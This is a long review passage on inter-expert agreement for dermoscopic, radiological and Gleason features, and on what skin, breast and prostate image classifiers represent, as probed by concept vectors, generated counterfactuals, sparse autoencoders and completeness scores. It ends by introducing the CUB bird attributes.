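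Liopyris and colleagues attribute the low kappas to this known quirk, and the low values do not show that experts cannot recognise a textbook veil. But the high figure comes from images chosen because they had a veil, so it is little evidence that experts can tell lesions with a veil from lesions without one. A researcher who scores a concept needs experts to make that distinction, so the figures of about 0.34 from ordinary mixtures of lesions are more relevant.

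Even on these images, the experts often disagreed about where the feature was. The researchers divided each image into about 1,000 regions and asked the experts to mark those that showed the feature. For the veil, all five experts agreed on only 11% of the regions that any of them had marked. Agreement was highest for the feature called typical network, at 36%, and for ten features there was no region that all five marked. This is a serious problem for studies that score a heatmap against one expert's outline.

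Experts sometimes confused features with opposite meanings. An atypical network suggests melanoma, while a typical one suggests a harmless mole. Yet when one expert marked an atypical network and another marked a typical one, the two areas overlapped by 53% on average. The overlap was 72% for irregular and regular globules, which also have opposite meanings.

Agreement improved when the researchers merged similar features. In images chosen to show a network, all the experts agreed that some kind of network was present. Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, reanalysed the ratings with the features in six broad groups and found median kappas from 0.30 for dots to 0.77 for vessels. They also recruited users of a phone app, few of them dermatologists, and kept only those who passed a test on images with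 known answers. These users agreed with a panel of dermatologists at 0.71 to 0.84, depending on the feature group.

Broad features are therefore easy to label reliably, even for non-specialists. But merging typical and atypical pigment networks into one feature removes the distinction that made the network useful for diagnosing melanoma.

### Descriptors in radiology

Radiologists' agreement varies just as widely. For breast masses on ultrasound, *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* reports a kappa of 0.66 for orientation, 0.45 for shape and 0.33 for margin. The kappa for the final category, which summarises how suspicious the mass is, was 0.35. *Ultrasonographic diagnosis of adnexal masses* reports a kappa of 0.38 for a four-point score of blood flow in ovarian masses, rising to 0.46 among the most experienced readers.

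Studies of lung CT report much higher agreement. In *A CT-based deep learning model for preoperative prediction*, two radiologists agreed at 0.95 on spiculation and 0.87 on lobulation. In *Density homogeneity as a crucial CT indicator*, agreement among three radiologists was above 0.80 for spiculation and margin and 0.77 for lobulation. Each group was rating scans for a single study and may have settled on definitions together beforehand. The figures therefore show that people can apply these descriptors consistently, but not that radiologists in different hospitals do.

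Another lung study, *Visual discrimination of screen-detected persistent from transient subsolid nodules*, found that pairs of readers agreed 95% of the time on whether a nodule was pulling on nearby structures, but only 47% of the time on the type of well-defined margin. These percentages are not corrected for chance, so the 95% may partly reflect how rare the sign is.

Experience reduces disagreement but does not remove it. *Interobserver agreement on line-field confocal optical coherence tomography image markers* tested agreement on ten signs in a newer type of skin scan. Experienced readers agreed more than novices on every sign, but overall agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.68.

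### The ceiling that disagreement puts on a score

Unreliable labels limit how well any detector can score. Suppose each rating is the sum of the lesion's true value for a feature and an error specific to the rater. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is then the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from real differences between lesions. A perfect detector reproduces the true values, so it accounts for a share ρ of the variance in one rater's labels, and its correlation with those labels is √ρ. For the veil, ρ is 0.34, so this correlation is about 0.58.

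Averaging several raters cancels some of their errors. The reliability of the average of *k* raters is

ρₖ = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

and the ceiling is √ρₖ. With 12 raters, the reliability for the veil is 4.08/4.74 = 0.86, which raises the ceiling to 0.93. The table applies both formulas to Carrera and colleagues' figures.

| Feature | Odds ratio for melanoma | Agreement (ρ) | Ceiling, one rater | Ceiling, 12 raters |
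|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural disorder (marked) | 6.6 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Blue-white veil | 2.3 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Atypical network | 2.8 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Shiny white structures | 2.5 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Regression | 2.0 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.77 |

Suppose a researcher takes labels from one rater and counts a concept as a match only if it correlates with those labels at 0.5 or more. Even a perfect detector of regression will fail this test, so the researcher will record regression as missed and won't be able to tell from the score that the labels were at fault.

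A detector can also agree with a rater more closely than other raters do. Under the same assumptions, two raters' veil labels correlate at only 0.34, whereas a perfect detector would correlate with one rater's labels at 0.58. A detector that reached 0.50 against one dermatologist would therefore agree with her better than a typical colleague does.

The calculation assumes that raters make independent errors. Averaging doesn't remove an error they share, so the "true value" in the formula is really the average opinion of a very large number of similar raters. For example, if most raters mistook the bluish areas of a regressing lesion for a veil, a confusion the online checklist tutorial warns about, a concept that responded only to real veils would fall short of the ceiling, while one that also responded to those bluish areas could reach it.

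It also assumes that the researcher keeps the votes as proportions, so that a lesion in which 11 of 12 raters saw a veil counts as a clearer case than one in which seven did. When Carrera and colleagues compared the checklists, they instead counted a feature as present if at least half the raters saw it. If the vote shares follow a bell curve centered on that cutoff, this lowers the correlation by about a fifth, reducing the veil's ceiling with 12 raters from 0.93 to 0.74. The loss is greater for features that most raters rarely see.

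Large public datasets, including CUB, often have far fewer than 12 raters per image. For a 2018 competition on skin images, one clinician labelled 2,595 images for five dermoscopic patterns. Kentley and colleagues note that all 23 algorithms entered did exceptionally badly, and think the likely reason is that only one person labelled the images.

Disagreement may itself be informative. Cheplygina and Pluim (2018), in *Crowd disagreement about medical images is informative*, had six first-year students rate skin lesions for asymmetry, border, colour and two other properties, then used the ratings of 96 lesions to predict melanoma. The average ratings gave an AUC of 0.99, and the spread of the ratings alone gave 0.71, apparently because the students disagreed more about harmless lesions. The students could look up the diagnoses, so the 0.99 is hard to trust and the 0.71 is uncertain. Still,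 if raters disagree more about some kinds of lesion than others, their errors are not the uniform noise that the formula assumes.

The diagnosis that the features are supposed to predict also depends on judgement. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* found an overall kappa of 0.70 among pathologists looking at tissue slides. Kappa was 0.73 for invasive melanoma but only 0.43 for melanoma that had not yet invaded, no better than the agreement on architectural disorder. At least for invasive melanoma, the diagnosis is a much more reliable label than most of the features.

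### Whether experts diagnose by the features

Even perfectly reliable labels might not describe how experts reach a diagnosis. Carrera and colleagues say that experts usually do not apply the checklists, which dermatologists developed mainly to help novices. An expert may diagnose a lesion from its overall impression and then look for criteria that fit the diagnosis. Half of the 130 participants in Carrera and colleagues' study preferred pattern analysis, which has no scoring formula, and 13 named the seven-point checklist as their method. Among the 40 experts in the 2003 study, 21 preferred pattern analysis and three preferred the seven-point checklist.

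Those experts also diagnosed better without a formula. With pattern analysis, they identified 83.7% of the melanomas and correctly ruled out melanoma in 83.4% of the harmless lesions. With the seven-point checklist and two other scoring methods, they identified a similar share of the melanomas, but the share of harmless lesions in which they correctly ruled out melanoma was 12 to 13 percentage points lower.

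Features still play a part in pattern analysis. Carrera and colleagues quote one definition of it as weighing up all the features of a lesion at once, and the experts in 2003 recorded networks, streaks and veils as part of it. They may have used the same features as the checklist but combined them more flexibly, for example by ignoring a veil in a lesion that was otherwise typical of a harmless blue mole.

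Experts can base a diagnosis on features and still agree more on the diagnosis than on the features, contrary to another common argument. In the 2003 study, agreement on the diagnosis was 0.55 with pattern analysis and 0.47 with the seven-point checklist, while agreement on the checklist's individual features ranged from 0.24 to 0.46. Adding up seven unreliable features cancels some of the errors, just as averaging raters does, so the total can be more reliable than its parts. We would therefore expect this pattern whether experts decided on the diagnosis or the features first. Carrera and colleagues tried to stop the diagnosis from influencing the choice of features by asking only for features, although they accept that participants may have formed a diagnosis anyway.

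An experiment at the University of Edinburgh gives more direct evidence that people can classify lesions without rules. Researchers built a program that displayed an unknown lesion surrounded by up to 12 reference images. The user clicked on the most similar one, saw a new set of images based on that choice, and after three steps settled on a final match. The program did not name or define any features. Medical students who used it before any clinical training in dermatology identified 99% of the test images correctly, compared with 16% for students who had to write down a diagnosis unaided. After a two-week dermatology placement, the unaided students reached 51%. Twenty members of the public using the program scored 96%.

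The comparison heavily favours the program. Its users only had to recognise a resemblance, while the other students had to recall a diagnosis. The test used just 12 images, all of typical lesions from five classes that did not include melanoma. The researchers had also arranged the reference images partly by diagnosis, so the program already contained some expert knowledge. The study shows that overall resemblance can be enough to sort typical lesions. It did not test how specialists work, and the users may have matched lesions by properties on an expert list without having words for them.

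Defenders of explicit features point to how they have helped teaching. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, says that dermoscopy matured by turning overall impressions into observable features. It also cites a pooled analysis of 40 studies in which pseudopods and shiny white structures were highly specific for melanoma. Explicit features do help teaching, but a list can train beginners well without describing what experts do once they no longer need it.

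### What radiologists see in half a second

In breast screening, researchers have tested overall impressions by showing radiologists a mammogram for half a second, too briefly to search it. Radiologists can still tell normal from abnormal mammograms better than chance. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, tested 23 radiologists on a harder set that included earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer. Some of these images had no visible sign of cancer, but the radiologists still rated them abnormal more often than chance would predict.

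This ability comes from training. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, people without radiological training performed at chance, even with unlimited time. For radiologists, the signal was about as strong with half a second of viewing as with unlimited time, so careful inspection doesn't seem to remove it.

The signal may come from the whole breast. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence* distinguishes a quick impression that guides the eye to a particular lesion from one that arises from overall texture, with no lesion to find. Radiologists detect something abnormal in the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other, which supports the second kind. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* found that texture measurements across the whole image predict what radiologists say after a glimpse.

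However, a first impression is no more reliable than a named feature. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* tested 39 radiologists twice. Agreement between them was 0.31, about the same as for the blue-white veil, and only 13 were consistent enough with their own earlier answers to meet the researchers' minimum standard. Radiologists perform better than chance after half a second, but this doesn't show that they normally diagnose this way, since in practice they go on to search the image and describe what they find.

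These experiments matter for scoring because an expert list can leave out cues that experts use. The BI-RADS terms for masses and calcifications describe things a radiologist can point to. If a model trained on mammograms had a concept that responded to diffuse texture throughout the breast, a judge working from those terms would mark it as unlisted, even though radiologists may be responding to the same texture without having a word for it.

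### Eight explanations of the same diagnosis

In *Explainable Neural Networks for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Jalaboi (2023) studied how specialists justify a diagnosis. Eight board-certified dermatologists diagnosed 554 photographs of acne, actinic keratosis, psoriasis, seborrheic dermatitis, viral warts and vitiligo, and explained each diagnosis by choosing features from a fixed vocabulary and marking each feature's location on the skin. They tended to give different explanations even when they agreed on the diagnosis.

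The vocabulary came from the dermatological literature, and two experienced dermatologists had reviewed it. The dermatologists were also supposed to give complete explanations. For psoriasis, a red plaque with silvery scales might be sufficient, but a complete explanation would also include any smaller raised spots and pale patches. The differences therefore reflect more than some dermatologists using other words or stopping once they had said enough.

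If eight specialists can agree on a diagnosis but explain it differently, a researcher who uses one specialist's explanation as ground truth will mark down concepts that another would have accepted. Jalaboi concludes that any evaluation should take several experts into account. In *Dermatological Diagnosis Explainability Benchmark for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova (2023) did this with 524 of the images. They combined the areas that all eight dermatologists had marked into one map per image, then used a version of F1 to score how well it overlapped with a network's heatmap.

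A network's score of 0.40 means little until we know what a dermatologist would get, so they compared each dermatologist's map with the combined map of the other seven. The 11 networks they tested averaged between 0.35 and 0.46. None fully matched the dermatologists overall, though Jalaboi reports that some outperformed them at locating particular features. As with the veil, a machine can agree with a group of experts better than one of those experts does, but this alone doesn't show that the machine detects more.

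### Which features are firm enough to score against

The evidence supports scoring against some features but not others, so a single score for a whole list mixes reliable features with unreliable ones. Experts agree reasonably well on whether vessels are visible, whether a network is present, and how asymmetrical or disordered a lesion looks. Agreement on these features is roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in most studies of ordinary lesions, and sometimes higher for the broad groups. Experts also agree reasonably well on the orientation of a breast mass on ultrasound. If several people supplied the labels and a concept matches none of these features, unreliable labels are unlikely to be the main reason.

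The blue-white veil and the atypical network are usable only with many raters. With one person's labels, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.58 for the veil and 0.46 for the network, but averaging the votes of a dozen people allows a fair test. Regression may also be usable with many raters if they are experienced, as in the 2003 and Madrid studies, but it is too unreliable with a mixed group. Structureless brown areas are not worth scoring, because agreement on them was 0.05 in the Madrid study. Liopyris and colleagues suggest that dermatologists may need to drop a few terms, including "broadened network" and "delicate network", because experts could not agree on them even in images chosen as perfect examples.

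The features experts agree on most are often less useful for diagnosis. Experts agree on whether a network is present but not on whether it is atypical, and only the second judgement helps much in identifying melanoma. Architectural disorder and asymmetry are the main exceptions, since experts agree on them fairly well and both are strongly linked to melanoma. They are also the hardest to match with a machine concept, because they describe the arrangement of the whole lesion, and a method that clusters small image patches can find only what fits inside a patch.

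Even a feature that experts agree on may be absent from the lesions being studied. In *Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas* (Hunziker, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023), seven dermatologists examined 40 melanomas no more than 5 mm across and saw irregular dots in 95% of them and a blue-white veil in none. Most of the criteria were designed for fully developed lesions, so a model trained to find melanomas at this early stage could be right to have no concept for the veil. It would rely more on features such as irregular dots, for which Carrera and colleagues found agreement of 0.06 to 0.13.

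## What medical image models learn of the expert lists

Researchers usually train a diagnostic network on images and diagnoses alone, without labels for expert features such as veils, spicules or glands. If the network represents these features anyway, they or things that accompany them probably helped with the diagnosis. Since 2018, researchers have looked for expert features in networks trained on skin, breast and prostate images. In early studies, they mostly tested what could be decoded from a network's activity. In later ones, they altered the image or the activity to find out what the network uses.

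### Dermoscopic criteria in a network's activity

Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, studied a trained network from a Brazilian group whose full system had the best melanoma score in a 2017 competition. The network sorts lesions into moles, melanomas and seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless growths that can resemble melanoma. For each dermoscopic criterion, they fitted concept activation vectors in one of the network's layers 20 times, using different samples. They compared these vectors with 50 others fitted to randomly labelled images.

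The labels came from Derm7pt and PH2. For each criterion, the table gives the number of images that show it and the diagnosis whose score rose when the researchers moved the network's activity towards that criterion.

| Criterion | Derm7pt (823 images) | PH2 (200 images) | Raises the score for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pigment network | 335 | 84 | mole |
| Atypical pigment network | 216 | 116 | melanoma |
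| Regular streaks | 96 | not labelled | mole |
| Irregular streaks | 237 | not labelled | melanoma |
| Regular dots and globules | 300 | 54 | mole |
| Irregular dots and globules | 390 | 59 | melanoma |
| Regression | 233 | 25 | melanoma |
| Blue-white veil | 182 | 36 | melanoma |
| Asymmetry in two axes | not labelled | 52 | melanoma |
| Three or more colours | not labelled | 39 | melanoma |

Every direction agrees with the dermatology literature. The decoding was less impressive. On Derm7pt, the classifiers for all the criteria beat the random baseline, although Lucieri and colleagues concede that the classifiers' accuracy may not seem very high. On PH2, many were close to the baseline, which the researchers attribute to the small number of examples. They ignored any PH2 criterion whose classifier was less than 55% accurate.

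The network departed from dermatologists' reasoning mainly on seborrheic keratoses. Most of the criteria that raised the melanoma score, including the veil and regression, also raised the score for these harmless growths. Lucieri and colleagues cite a study that found dots, blue-grey areas and network-like structures in seborrheic keratoses, so the network may have learned a real association.

Another explanation is possible because the researchers fitted the vectors on collections of moles and melanomas. If veils are more common among the melanomas, a vector that separates images with and without a veil will point partly from "mole" to "melanoma". Moving along it would then raise the melanoma score even if the network had no representation of veils, and it could raise the score for anything else that does not look like a mole. Randomly labelled images do not control for this. A better control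 would compare melanomas with and without a veil.

The agreement that Lucieri and colleagues found in one network in 2020 is weak evidence about other networks. Rahman and colleagues (2026) applied concept activation vectors to many skin classifiers and compared the resulting rankings of the seven checklist features. The rankings correlated at only 0.32 on average between two networks of the same design trained from different random starting points, and at 0.07 between different classifiers. When Rahman and colleagues instead altered features in generated images, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.72, respectively.

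### Changing the image until the diagnosis flips

To find out what dermatology classifiers rely on, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues altered images until the diagnosis changed, then asked dermatologists what was different. The study first appeared in May 2023 as *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and a journal published it that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

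The researchers examined five classifiers. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic network whose developers said it performed at the level of dermatologists. ModelDerm is an academic network from 2018, and a later version is approved for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are phone apps. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, is a smaller version of the system that won a 2020 competition. Each had to distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes in dermoscopic images and in clinical photographs taken with an ordinary camera.

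The researchers trained a separate image generator for each classifier and each type of image. The generator takes an image and a target score, and must produce a realistic image that the classifier gives that score. It must also be able to convert the result back to something close to the original, which discourages drastic changes. The researchers also modified an earlier version of the technique so that training did not reward the generator for changing features that don't affect the classifier's score.

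Each pair consisted of two versions of one original image, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists compared the pairs from 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical photographs for each of the five classifiers, 960 pairs in all. They did not know which version was which, and the pairs from different classifiers were shuffled together. For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and named the differences they could see, at first in their own words. The researchers later turned these words into a menu, but the dermatologists could still add terms, so no expert list restricted their answers.

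| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Most frequent difference for all five; towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| Atypical pigment network | Affected DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant |
| Blue-white veil | Affected some classifiers, most clearly SIIM-ISIC |
| Regression or structureless areas | Usually towards malignant on dermoscopic images |
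| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Towards benign or malignant, depending on the classifier |
| Hair | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, but sometimes towards malignant on clinical photographs |
| More prominent skin grooves | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm; rarely noted for the others |
| Pinker background | Towards benign or malignant, depending on the classifier |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant; second most frequent difference on clinical photographs |

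The dermatologists noted darker pigmentation in most of the pairs. They too regard a darker lesion as more suspicious, but overall darkness is not on the seven-point checklist. A strict judge would therefore mark a darkness concept as unlisted, though a lenient one might match it to irregular pigmentation. ModelDerm's reversed response to darkness occurred on dermoscopic images, which its training data did not include.

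No established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes the attributes of the surrounding skin, though some, such as brown spots, could indicate sun exposure. Others may reflect chance patterns in the training data. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), the study's co-author Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a classifier could associate hair with melanoma if the melanomas in its training images happened to be on hairy skin.

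These image pairs are much better evidence that the classifier uses an attribute than a concept vector is, because every pair differs in ways that changed the classifier's answer. But most pairs differ in several ways at once, so the counts do not measure how much each difference contributed. An attribute may also have a high count because it applies to many images, and both dermatologists may have missed a subtle change with a large effect. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their generators could not separate darker skin from dimmer lighting.

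Colour was the only attribute the researchers could test on its own. Software can change an image's tint without changing its structures, but they had no equally clean way to add or remove an atypical network. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 of their dermoscopic images and recorded the change in the classifiers' outputs. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the generated pairs had suggested. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, which runs from 0 to 1. This confirms that at least some classifiers use colour balance, which can vary with the camera or the lighting.

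DeGrave and colleagues also used the dermatologists' choices of the more suspicious image to measure how far each classifier agreed with the dermatologists. Scanoma agreed most on both types of image, but it was not the most accurate. On clinical photographs, for example, SIIM-ISIC outperformed every other classifier, although it was trained on none. Choosing the classifier that agreed most with specialists would therefore have meant choosing a less accurate one. This does not establish a general rule, because the study compared only five classifiers and measured agreement on generated images.

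Rahman and colleagues have since tested the leading attribute, pigmentation, on more classifiers. Increasing it in generated images raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on one collection and all six trained on another. The log-odds rose by an average of 3.12 and 4.01 respectively, which multiplied the predicted odds of melanoma by about 23 and 55. Adjusted for how much each network's output normally varies, the response was about four times that of networks trained on shuffled diagnoses. The effect of regression did not replicate in the second collection.

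This extends the finding about darkness to 21 newly trained networks and adds the comparison with shuffled labels that the 2023 study lacked. But it does not isolate pigmentation, because the same change to the images also made them look more veiled.

### Breast imaging

In 2018, experts could name 45 of the 60 influential units that Wu and colleagues selected from their mammogram network. The names included spiculation, the edge of a circumscribed mass, and calcified blood vessels.

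The 60 units were a small part of the layer, but they were much more important than their number suggests. Wu and colleagues ranked the eight most influential units for each test image. The 20 units chosen for the malignant class filled 76% of those places, compared with 70% for the benign class and 59% for the normal class.

The network misclassified one benign mass as malignant, and the most influential unit was one that an expert had labelled as detecting calcified vessels, a harmless finding. Either the unit responded to something else, or the network treated a sign that reassures radiologists as evidence of cancer. A score based on matched names would count this unit as a success either way.

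Wu and colleagues also compared the names of influential units with the radiologists' written reports, using a measure of how closely related the words are. The score was 0.627 for the top unit on each image and 0.533 for the top eight. These figures are hard to interpret without scores for randomly chosen unit names, which might also be high because all the names come from breast imaging.

*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) went further by intervening inside Mammo-CLIP, a vision-language model trained on mammograms and their reports. The model had added classifiers for two findings, masses and suspicious calcifications. A sparse autoencoder decomposed the model's activity into 16,384 latent features. Nakka ranked these by their average activity in images with a finding and in images without it, then switched groups of them off.

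When Nakka kept only about ten top items for each class and set the rest to zero, the AUC nearly returned to its original value in several cases. Accuracy dropped sharply when Nakka removed more than ten top items and kept the others. The classifiers therefore seem to depend on a very small part of the code. With the full code, the fine-tuned versions had AUCs of 0.98 for calcifications and 0.86 for masses.

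It is less clear that this small part consists of what radiologists look for. Nakka drew boxes around the most active areas for each item and compared them with radiologists' boxes, counting a hit if the overlap was at least a quarter. The top ten items in the fine-tuned model scored between 0.005 and 0.278 for calcifications and between 0 and 0.316 for masses, where 1 is perfect detection. Some items are therefore often active in the right place, but others almost never are. Based on example heatmaps, Nakka describes the match as weaker for masses, but the average score was higher for masses (0.17) than for calcifications (0.11).

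One of the top items for calcifications was active in a background region whether or not an image had calcifications. Nakka takes this as a sign that the model partly relies on irrelevant features. But a ranking by average activity favours items that are active everywhere, and removing items as a group cannot show what any one of them does. The study also did not test removing other, equally active items for comparison, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from disrupting the network rather than from losing information about calcifications.

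Both findings are also much broader than the terms on the BI-RADS list. The classifiers learned from labels for "mass" and "suspicious calcification", so it would be surprising if they did not represent these findings. The study did not examine whether Mammo-CLIP makes the harder distinction between a spiculated margin and an indistinct one.

### Prostate cancer and the features without names

Zafeiriou and colleagues (November 2026) ran the best-controlled intervention so far, on Gleason grading. They compared removing the items named after gland types with removing 20 matched sets of unnamed items for each pattern. Removing the named items had by far the larger effect.

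The 69 named items make up 3.4% of the code, but in tumour tissue they account for a median of 42% of its activity, compared with 12% elsewhere. When the researchers removed the items for well-formed glands, which indicate pattern 3, calls of pattern 4 rose by 52% and calls of pattern 5 by 19%. The network evidently uses well-formed glands as evidence against a higher grade, much as a pathologist would.

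Some names are more reliable than others. To check them, the researchers added up the activity of the items for each gland type and tested how well the total located areas that at least two of three pathologists had marked. The AUC was 0.95 for cords of cells, 0.92 for well-formed glands and 0.90 for cribriform glands, which have many small holes. It was only 0.76 for poorly formed and fused glands and 0.72 for comedonecrosis, which is dead tissue in the middle of a gland. The AUC varied by less than 0.01 across repeated training runs, even with new autoencoders, for all but comedonecrosis.

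We do not know how well the 69 named items would grade cancer on their own, because the grading network uses all 2,048 items and Zafeiriou and colleagues report no version limited to the 69. With all the items, the network performs well. On one set of biopsies, its agreement with three pathologists ranged from 0.75 to 0.80 (weighted kappa), compared with 0.75 to 0.84 among the pathologists themselves.

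Expert features alone can identify at least pattern 5 well. The researchers combined the named items for cords, solid groups and comedonecrosis into a single map, without a further network. They tested it on 101 tissue samples held out from training, using areas that six pathologists had marked as pattern 5. The map's AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.67 to 0.90 for the full grading network, and the map did better for five of the six pathologists. The comparison favours the map because the researchers had fitted the named items on small tissue cores like those in the test, whereas the grading network had learned from needle biopsies.

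The named items are clearly not enough for pattern 4, but that doesn't show that the calls that survived their removal rest on something spurious. Pathologists do have a name, glomeruloid glands, for the pattern 4 gland type that had no items of its own. It went unnamed in the code because at least two readers had agreed on it in too few places to assign reliable items.

An item or unit can also lack a name because it responds to a combination of familiar features, a valid cue that nobody has described, or an artefact of the scanner. The 15 units that neither expert could name in Wu and colleagues' network were among its most influential, so they probably contributed to the diagnosis. Zafeiriou and colleagues kept the unnamed items so that the grading network would not lose evidence that the labels did not yet cover.

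### How much performance the listed features preserve

Removing a feature tests whether the model needs it. Another test, for what researchers call **completeness**, keeps only the expert features and measures how much of the model's performance remains. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a completeness score based on how accurately a second predictor performs using only the concept scores. If the concepts are complete, the rest of the network's activity adds nothing to the prediction.

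A low completeness score means that the model probably relies on information that the concepts miss. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that users label more concepts and try again. It also notes that researchers can calculate completeness for the true labels instead of the model's predictions. The two scores can differ because a set of features may be enough to diagnose melanoma without reproducing the model's mistakes.

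For skin lesions, the most useful figures come from Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou's *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). They fitted concept vectors for eight dermoscopic criteria from Derm7pt, using 50 pairs of images for each. They then reduced a trained network's activity for each image to one number per criterion and trained a linear classifier on those numbers. *SkinCon* (2023) did the same with 22 features that dermatologists had labelled in images of skin disease, and reported results by skin tone on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale.

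Studies often report the restricted model's AUC as a percentage of the full model's. This is misleading because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. Wesp and colleagues, for instance, report that ten autoencoder items recover 87.8% of a medical network's performance at identifying anatomy. By the same calculation, their network with random weights would "recover" up to 72%. It is fairer to subtract 0.5 from both figures first:

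completeness = (AUC with the features alone − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

The table applies this formula to the published results. The ten items in the last two rows, which are not expert features, show how much a short code can preserve when researchers do not have to choose from a list.

| Task and source | Features kept | Full model | Features alone | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
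| Skin cancer, HAM10000 images (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | 8 expert criteria | 0.963 | 0.947 | 97% |
| Melanoma, ISIC images (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | 8 expert criteria | 0.821 | 0.736 | 74% |
| Malignancy, skin types III–IV (*SkinCon*) | 22 expert features | 0.632 | 0.727 | 172% |
| Malignancy, skin types V–VI (*SkinCon*) | 22 expert features | 0.528 | 0.542 | 150% |
| Anatomy, medical network (Wesp and colleagues) | 10 autoencoder items | 0.907 | about 0.80 | 73% |
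| Anatomy, general network (Wesp and colleagues) | 10 autoencoder items | 0.912 | about 0.75 | 61% |

The figure of 97% probably overstates how much of the network's learned information about skin cancer the eight criteria contain. Because the network learned to recognise skin cancer on HAM10000, much of its activity on those images probably varies with the diagnosis. A vector fitted for "veil" can pick up some of that variation, just as the features in a bottleneck model can leak information about the class. Testing eight random directions in the same activity would show how much of the 97% comes from this effect.

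The ISIC images were a harder test because the network had not been trained on them. On these images, the eight criteria preserved about three quarters of the network's performance above chance. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a second predictor that could use the rest of the network's activity, the AUC rose from 0.736 to 0.801, which preserved 94% of the above-chance performance. The size of the gain is uncertain because the higher AUC has a large standard error (0.056), but the result suggests the network contains useful information that the eight criteria leave out.

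The *SkinCon* percentages exceed 100 because the original model did little better than guessing on the darkest skin, so even a small improvement produces a large ratio. The new classifier may also have done better simply because the researchers had fitted it afresh. Some of the features it associated with malignancy did not match clinical expectations, which shows that a model restricted to expert features can still use them in ways experts would not.

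Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues built a decision tree from Derm7pt features. Its AUC of 0.88 measures the other kind of completeness, how well the features reproduce the classifier's own decisions. Rescaled so that guessing is 0 and perfect reproduction is 1, the AUC becomes 0.76, which is close to the ISIC figure. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different networks and measured different things.

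High completeness shows that the expert features' scores contain the information needed for the diagnosis, but not that the model uses those features. Low completeness does not make the remainder suspect, because completeness measures only how large the remainder is. In the ISIC test, the remainder could include dermoscopic signs missing from the eight, useful cues that no list contains, and differences between hospitals.

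### What holds across specialties

In all three specialties, neural networks, including those trained only on diagnoses, represent some expert features. The evidence that they use these features is strongest for large, conspicuous ones, such as a dark lesion or the overall arrangement of glands, and much weaker for the fine distinctions specialists use to separate similar cases. This difference may partly reflect what researchers have been able to test, since it is easier to darken an image than to make a pigment network slightly more irregular.

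A failure to find an expert feature in a network may also reflect the labels. Rahman and colleagues trained a network on expert labels for the seven-point checklist, then tested it on PH2 images from another hospital. It detected streaks, regression and blue-whitish veil with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.92, but its AUC for telling atypical from typical pigment networks was only 0.58. Dermatologists also agree poorly on that distinction in some studies. If a network trained to make the distinction can barely do so, failing to find it in a melanoma classifier is weak evidence about what the classifier has learned.

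Models differ considerably in how they respond to all but the most conspicuous features. The five dermatology classifiers all responded to darkness, but a blue-white veil affected mainly one of them, and the same pink tint shifted the predictions of two in opposite directions. Results from one network, especially one several years old, should not be generalised to "AI" in dermatology.

No study has found that a list accounts for everything an accurate model uses. A list seems to leave less unexplained when experts define the label by its features, as with Gleason patterns, than when the label records an outcome, such as survival. Removing the named gland types eliminated nearly all the calls for two of the three Gleason patterns, whereas routine features accounted for only 18% of the variance in the colorectal survival model's scores. These results measure different things, but both are consistent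 with that difference.

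## Bird field marks as a benchmark

Most medical image collections have too few expert labels to train a concept bottleneck model on a hundred features. Much of the appeal of the CUB-200-2011 collection is that bird photographs are easier to label, because anyone can say whether a wing looks black. However, its labels are further from expert features than the medical lists are.

### Where the attributes came from

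To build the collection described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues took species names from an online field guide and searched Flickr for photographs, which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then filtered. They based the attributes on whatbird.com, a bird identification website, and chose 28 properties, such as belly colour, which has 15 possible values. Treating each value as a separate yes-or-no attribute gives 312 attributes. All are visual, and most describe the colour, pattern or shape of one body part.

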